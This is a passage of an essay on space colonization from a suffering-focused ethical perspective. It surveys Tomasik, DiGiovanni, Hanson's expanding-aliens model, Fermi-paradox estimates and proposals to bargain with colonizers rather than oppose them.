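Tomasik gives the most developed version of this idea in Reducing Suffering's *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*. He has roughly 10% credence that he would come to see suffering in much of the physical world. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, compared with about 10¹⁰ humans. If each atom had even 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience as a person, the atoms together would have as much sentience as humanity.

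Tomasik offers several weak reasons for giving an atom any weight at all. Two protons placed close together push each other apart, which very roughly resembles a hand pulling back from a hot stove. The hand's reflex is vastly more complex, but he can't find a point at which a process becomes too simple to matter. One could object that moving away from something isn't evidence of pain, as Pearce's unfeeling robot illustrates. Tomasik would reply that the idea that everything has a mind is a moral attitude people may adopt towards physical processes, not a claim about a hidden fact. His 10% is therefore largely a guess about his own future values.

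If he did adopt it, he would think that space already contained suffering, rather than seeing it as a mostly painless place that settlers might fill with suffering. A civilization might then try to shift matter into forms that suffer less. Tomasik wonders, for instance, whether processes in the Sun are more painful than those in asteroids, though he admits that working this out seems almost absurd at present. But if sentience in physics depends directly on energy, conservation of energy might mean that nobody can change how much sentience exists.

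Even if people could change physical processes, they might increase the suffering in them. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik is fairly hopeful, because he thinks most people would support re-engineering these processes to contain less suffering if it didn't mean sacrificing much happiness or anything else they valued. He is more pessimistic on the website Reducing Suffering. Processes that resemble seeking should be about as common as those that resemble avoidance, so an average person might well decide that physics contains more happiness than suffering and want more of it. Others would want more because they value existence or complexity for its own sake. It may also be easier to create more physics than to eliminate what exists.

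On the other hand, if physics looked miserable even to the average person, people would presumably want less of it. A change that removed suffering without shrinking anything would suit almost everyone. Tomasik finds the balance unclear, and isn't sure that people who give priority to suffering should promote concern for physics, in case others respond by expanding it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention his dissent in a footnote and say their argument matters less to people who expect their considered values to be opposed to most of humanity's. But they offer the argument especially to suffering-focused readers, who have the most reason to expect such opposition. Someone who wants less of the physics that suffers, in a civilization that wants more physics of every kind, can't assume that altruistic spending will further their goals.

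### Leaving the decision to descendants

Another hope is that nobody needs to settle these questions now. Humanity could survive, learn more, and let wiser descendants decide whether to colonize space. Extinction would permanently remove that choice, and the benefit of keeping it open is called option value.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is little value in leaving the decision about colonization to our descendants. To turn it down for moral reasons, descendants would need better judgement than people have today and the will to resist strong economic incentives. They would also have to be so well coordinated that no group colonized space on its own. Descendants who met these conditions would probably colonize space fairly humanely anyway. The worst futures are more likely to be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, who would not want to stop.

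They illustrate this with made-up numbers. On a suffering-focused view, colonization might be worth −100 if indifferent agents carried it out and −10 if good ones did. The good agents could decide not to go, which would turn their −10 into 0, but the −100 would remain. If the two cases were equally likely, the option not to go would improve the average only from −55 to −50.

Lukas Gloor, another writer on suffering-focused priorities, makes a similar objection in a passage quoted in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*. He expects most future suffering to come from events that become irreversible before compassionate people can take control. DiGiovanni adds, in the same collection, that civilizations which settled space before reflecting might end up too far apart to coordinate. Soon after colonization began, it could therefore be too late to stop it.

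Tomasik objects to option value because he expects that most humans who discovered an enormous new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. They wouldn't have to be malicious or careless to do this, and more reflection wouldn't necessarily change their decision if they concluded that more minds are worth having.

Gloor leaves some room for option value, partly because descendants might discover that failing to act allows more suffering than anyone now realizes. They could then relieve suffering that would otherwise continue, whereas staying at home would only avoid harm they would cause themselves. The chance of rescue is therefore a better reason to want wise descendants than the chance that they might stay at home. But rescue would still happen only in futures where people with the right values were in control.

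### Can anyone estimate this at all?

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) questions whether such numbers mean much. He argues that ordinary expected value calculations need a list of possible outcomes, but people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and intuition can't make up for the missing ones precisely enough to show which strategy is better. He restated the argument and invited critiques in *Cluelessness* (2026).

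This matters for Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument because they expect most of the benefit to come from discoveries nobody has thought of. Such a discovery could reveal suffering to relieve, but it could equally reveal a new way to cause suffering. They lean towards expecting relief because they expect future agents to share most of our considered values, which is also the assumption behind the 40 to 1 figure. If DiGiovanni's later argument is right, his own figure of 10 to 1 is no more reliable than that one.

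*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) considers what follows if people know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will be good on balance. In its strong form, this ignorance makes work on existential risk less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

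## Should suffering reducers support, oppose or try to shape space colonization?

If humans don't colonize space, another civilization might settle the region they would have taken, and it might be crueller. Someone who expects human colonization to add suffering could therefore still support it as the lesser evil. This argument would hold even if there were no alien animals to rescue.

### When would going first be better?

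In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik tests the argument with a simple model that counts only suffering. He supposes that colonization guided by human values would score −0.5 and colonization by aliens −1. If humans stay home, the expected score is −1 times the probability that aliens come later. Colonizing first is therefore better only if that probability is above 0.5.

But humane people might lose control of Earth's expansion, either because competition distorts their values or because a rogue AI takes over. Tomasik supposes a 50% chance of this and assumes the result would be as bad as colonization by aliens. Colonization from Earth then scores −0.75 on average, and the threshold rises to 0.75. He suspects that 50% is too optimistic, given how often one dominant power has replaced another on Earth. With an 80% chance of losing control, the threshold would be 0.9.

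A rogue AI might also be better or worse than aliens, and aliens might lose control to a rogue AI of their own. Tomasik gives a formula that allows for both. The table applies it with a 50% chance of a rogue AI for humans and for aliens.

| Score of colonization by a rogue AI | Going first is better if the probability of alien colonization is above |
|---|---|
| 0 (no suffering) | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 |
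| −1 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.83 |
| −10 | 0.95 |

The worse a rogue AI would be, the less it matters whether humans or aliens build it, so it is better for humans to colonize space first only if aliens would almost certainly do so otherwise. The required probability of alien colonization falls below 0.5 only if a rogue AI would reduce suffering on balance.

DiGiovanni states the condition more generally in his reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. Alien colonization has to be worse than human colonization by a factor greater than one divided by the probability that aliens would come. If that probability is one in ten, alien colonization has to be more than ten times as bad.

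He adds that even this slightly overstates the case for going first, because latecomers reach less space. If humanity died out, another species on Earth would presumably need millions of years to reach our level of technology, and alien colonizers might need billions. If these latecomers could settle only half as much space as humans, they would have to be more than twenty times as bad in the same example for going first to be better.

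### Is anyone else coming?

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the best-known reason to think so in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They assume that advanced life has to pass several "hard steps", each of which usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing all of them grows as the available time raised to the power of the number of steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can outlive the Sun many times over, so unless their planets are unsuitable, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, which makes humans seem remarkably early.

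To explain this, Hanson and colleagues propose that some civilizations expand quickly and stop others from arising in the space they take, so a species like ours can appear only before they arrive. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. On this model, we don't see them because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. Their light reaches a place only shortly before they do, so they already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen. If the model is right, aliens will almost certainly colonize whatever space humans leave.

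The model depends on the assumption that there were hard steps. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may not have been any. They suggest that humans appeared late in Earth's habitable lifetime because the planet's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If they are right, humans' early appearance in the universe is weaker evidence for fast-expanding aliens, but intelligent life should be more common, which makes it harder to explain why none has reached Earth. Even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, a hundredth of its age.

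There may be no aliens to help. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the lack of any sign of aliens seems puzzling only because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation. In its toy example, nine factors are multiplied to give the chance of intelligent life at each star. If every factor is exactly 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars is virtually certain to contain intelligent life. If each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low factors can make the product tiny. Sampling from published estimates of the real factors gave about a 30% chance that humans are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that they are alone in the observable universe. These figures don't take into account the lack of any sign of aliens, which makes an empty galaxy more likely.

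Radio silence is weak evidence about whether colonizers exist. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate the chance that Earth would have received a signal in the roughly 65 years it has been able to. The median is below 42% across a wide range of assumptions, and below 6% if other planets take as long as Earth did to produce a technological species. But they assume that signals carry only on the order of hundreds of light years, and they don't model civilizations that spread. A civilization could be on its way from another galaxy without our having detected its signals.

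Searches for waste heat are more relevant because their target is the kind of colonizer that Tomasik's energy argument describes. A civilization that used most of a galaxy's starlight would re-emit the energy as infrared radiation. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports that a survey using data from the WISE infrared telescope found no obvious galaxy of this sort. However, astronomers see distant galaxies as they were long ago. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes a model by the physicist S. Jay Olson in which expanding civilizations are typically around a billion light years away. If colonizers had taken over a galaxy at that distance within the last billion years, we could not see it yet.

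*Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closest to estimating the probability in Tomasik's model. Its best guess is that other civilizations would claim 84% of the resources available to humanity's descendants if humanity never expanded, and its conservative estimate is 64%. If these shares are used as the probability in the model, and the chance of losing control is 50%, then 84% is enough to favour going first but 64% isn't.

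Both figures rely on evidential decision theory, in which people treat their own choice as evidence of what anyone exactly like them will choose. Up to a point, a universe with more civilizations contains more exact copies of us, so crowded universes get more weight in the calculation. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice count. The universes with most at stake are then those where humanity is alone and could colonize everything. Nobody would replace us in those universes, so the 84% claim would be mostly wrong.

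Evidential reasoning also gives more weight to a point that Tomasik mentions but considers weak. If civilizations tend to make similar decisions, a human decision not to colonize space is some evidence that other civilizations won't either.

Tomasik finds it hard to defend a probability above 75%, though he acknowledges an argument that it is quite high. The newer work hasn't narrowed the range much, since someone could still put the probability close to 100% if persuaded by Hanson, or close to 0% if persuaded that life is extremely rare.

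### Would they be crueller?

Even a probability close to 1 isn't enough unless aliens would be worse than humans. Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilization. Humans seem much more empathetic than the average animal on Earth, which he attributes partly to parental care and partly to trade. But he notes that any species able to build spacecraft might need some of the same traits. He also expects people to prefer human morals to a random alien society's because they grew up with them, which is a reason to discount humans' opinion of themselves.

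DiGiovanni finds evidence on both sides. People have extended moral concern from their own tribe to other humans and, partly, to animals. They have also committed genocide, built factory farms and shown a degree of planned aggression unique among primates. Aliens may well share our concern for strangers if it tends to follow from economic development, but they may lack it if it is an accident of particular human cultures.

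A reader of DiGiovanni's essay pointed out that civilizations determined to spread life whatever the consequences would probably colonize more space than compassionate ones that expand only under certain conditions. This selection effect could make the typical colonizer worse than the typical civilization. But the same effect would apply to humans, and the people who end up leading Earth's expansion may not be the kindest.

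Tomasik expects human simulations to be more likely than alien ones to contain suffering, so even an alien civilization indifferent to suffering might create less of it than humans would. DiGiovanni similarly argues that beings whose goals are unrelated to human values would tend to create less of both what humans value and what humans fear.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars*, another post in the LessWrong series, argues that we should expect aliens to produce about as much value as humans, since we know so little about either. It adds that the civilizations that take most of space will have won similar contests. They will probably be carbon-based and descended from social animals, and their leading societies will have been good at trade and science. The post leaves out the arguments against this view, and similar origins don't guarantee similar treatment of the powerless, which can differ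 enormously even between human societies.

If aliens would be exactly as bad as humans, human colonization never reduces expected suffering, because aliens are never certain to take the space humans would leave empty. But if other civilizations would take 84% of that space and treat it just as badly, staying home would prevent only 16% of the suffering. So if there are many other civilizations, the case for opposing colonization is weaker, and some people have a reason to support it.

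### An empty sky and the case for rescue

Pearce concludes from the lack of any sign of alien civilizations that any rescue is up to humans. If so, humans also have no rivals to get ahead of, so a suffering reducer can't combine this argument with the claim that humans must colonize space before other civilizations do.

Hanson's model is a partial exception, since in it the sky looks empty even while colonizers are on their way. On the model's figures, none would arrive for at least about 200 million years. Pearce expects his probes to cover the galaxy within tens of millions of years, so they would still reach the suffering animals there long before anyone else could.

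Whether any such animals exist depends partly on what the hard steps are. The candidates that Mills and colleagues found most often in earlier work are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Only the last could explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations and still leave many animals to rescue.

A barrier could also lie in humanity's future. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a galaxy-spanning civilization. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains that if the filter is behind us, humanity is rare and lucky. If it is ahead of us, there might be many planets with animals and technological species, almost none of which ever reach another star. That would leave plenty of suffering and nobody else to relieve it, but humans would probably fail to reach those planets too.

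### Is it wrong to prevent a nuclear war?

Suffering reducers can't confidently favor colonization on these grounds. In a 2013 forum essay, Tomasik said that if he had to decide at once whether to press a button that would stop humanity's descendants from colonizing the galaxy, he would press it. But he argued that this doesn't mean he should oppose efforts to keep humanity alive.

People who work to reduce extinction risk mostly try to prevent wars, pandemics and other disasters, which are much more likely to damage civilization than to end it. The survivors of a nuclear war might become more frightened, tribal and aggressive. If their descendants colonized space, they might do so more cruelly than a civilization that had avoided the war. Preventing the war therefore makes colonization slightly more likely but also more humane.

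Tomasik illustrated this with nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. He scored bad colonization at −1 and good colonization at +1. With a 70% chance of bad colonization, the average is −0.4. He then assumed a 0.4% chance that nuclear winter would permanently halt technology. Preventing nuclear winter would then do expected harm of 0.4 × 0.004, or 0.0016.

He assumed 40 survivable nuclear disasters for each permanent halt, which gives a 16% chance of a survivable disaster. He also assumed a 20% chance of colonization and a future that would be 5% less barbaric without the disaster. The benefit of prevention is 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2, which is also 0.0016, so the two effects cancel. He admitted that he had "rigged the numbers" to get this result, though he thought them plausible.

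The calculation seems to overstate the harm. Tomasik applies the 20% chance of colonization to the benefit but not to the harm, although a civilization that escapes nuclear winter still might not colonize space. Applying the same factor to the harm reduces it to 0.00032, a fifth of the benefit. The effects would then cancel if the future were only 1% less barbaric. But nobody knows whether a war today would affect how people treat digital minds thousands of years from now. It might have no effect if competition rather than human choice ends up shaping the future.

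The argument also works better for some disasters than for others. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would leave no brutalized survivors, so preventing one would make colonization more likely but wouldn't make the colonizers any kinder. Tomasik was more worried about work on nanotechnology risks than about work on war or pandemics, because he thought the nanotechnology work focused more narrowly on extinction. He wasn't sure about work on controlling AI, since he couldn't tell whether a rogue AI would cause more suffering than a friendly one.

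In a note dated 19 March 2013, he said that after more reading he found the essay less convincing and worried more that people working to prevent extinction might be causing astronomical suffering in expectation. DiGiovanni later objected that even if preventing lesser catastrophes is good, people who aim specifically to prevent extinction won't be the most efficient at preventing those catastrophes. He thinks suffering reducers would do better to work directly on s-risks and on cooperation.

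### Why not fight it?

Tomasik and DiGiovanni both deny that believing colonization would probably be a moral disaster justifies trying to stop it by almost any means. DiGiovanni argues that anyone who deliberately tried to make extinction more likely, especially by violence, would disgrace the cause of reducing suffering and might cause catastrophes that humanity survived in a worse state. Such a person might also be wrong about ethics. DiGiovanni defends only the choice not to prioritize preventing extinction.

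Tomasik's reasons are mostly strategic. He expects that somebody will develop the technology whatever suffering reducers do, and that its developers will hold most of the world's power. Hostility would make those developers less willing to listen to suffering reducers. He points out that the Unabomber's attacks gave opponents of technology a bad name, and fears that "suffering reducer" could become a term of abuse in the same way.

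He proposes a bargain instead. Suffering reducers would let others expand into space, and in return the colonizers would take precautions against suffering, such as not spreading wildlife and not simulating beings that suffer. Suffering reducers would give up a tiny chance of preventing colonization for a much better chance of preventing some of the harm. They would also gain if colonization reduced suffering anyway, which he thinks is about 30% likely. Donors on opposite sides could start a small version now by cancelling their donations to each side and funding a project that both support.

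Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies never cheated first. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't cheat first either, though they may stop cooperating for a while if the colonizers ignore their concerns.

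The bargain is weaker than cooperation in a repeated game, where players benefit from cooperating because cheaters can expect retaliation. Today's suffering reducers have little power to retaliate, and they will have none over a colony that leaves for another star. Colonizers also have little reason to make concessions to end resistance if, as Tomasik estimates, it has only a small chance of success. The bargain is still plausible because the precautions might require very little sacrifice from colonizers. Most people already dislike suffering, and somebody who wants a galaxy full of happy minds loses almost nothing by agreeing not to create miserable ones.

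People can also try to shape colonization without deciding whether it should happen. In the 2013 essay, Tomasik gives a made-up example in which a sum of money could either change the probability of colonization by a millionth of a percent or reduce the expected suffering from colonization by two millionths of a percent. If colonization is more likely than not, the second is the better use of the money. Few people would spend money to oppose it, which is another advantage.

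### Torres and Ćirković

Phil Torres and Milan Ćirković disagree about whether humans should expand into space. As Ćirković describes the argument, Torres expects colonists to split into many species with different cultures and religions. With no common government to restrain them, they would live in constant fear of one another and fight wars that caused enormous suffering.

Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres never considers extraterrestrial life. If humans give up on space, they leave its resources to whichever species doesn't. Even if humanity is the first intelligent species in the galaxy, Ćirković writes, the "second, third, or 275th" will colonize it instead. He thinks people who worry about s-risks should object to this, since nothing guarantees that aliens would inflict less suffering than humans.

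Ćirković also thinks Torres's argument defeats itself. If expansion leads to endless war, some alien faction could easily enslave or exterminate a humanity confined to Earth. If expansion can be peaceful, Torres is wrong, and humans who stayed home might survive only in a kind of zoo among friendly aliens. Ćirković concedes in a footnote that a peaceful galaxy run by aliens could be highly desirable on some ethical views, even if humans never fulfilled their potential.

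Ćirković is right that any estimate of how space colonization would affect suffering must include aliens, but he doesn't make such an estimate. He has no guarantee that aliens would be kinder than humans, but that isn't evidence that they would be crueller. In Tomasik's model, human colonization reduces expected suffering only if aliens would be crueller by a margin that depends on how likely they are to come. Ćirković treats their coming as practically certain, though he also says that we should plan for both possibilities because we don't know whether they exist. His point about self-defence gives humans a reason to fear for themselves, but for someone who counts all suffering equally, an attack on Earth would matter much less than what happened in the rest of the galaxy.

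Still, Ćirković accepts that concern about s-risks belongs in any serious discussion of humanity's future in space, which is more or less what Tomasik asks colonizers to grant. The two would find it harder to agree on enforcement. Ćirković finds it repugnant to suppress freedom and diversity in order to prevent future wars. A ban on simulations that suffer would also restrict freedom, though only the freedom to harm others, which most liberal societies already restrict. But enforcing the ban would require an authority that could inspect and shut down computers around distant stars, and an authority with that much power could also cause suffering on a vast scale.
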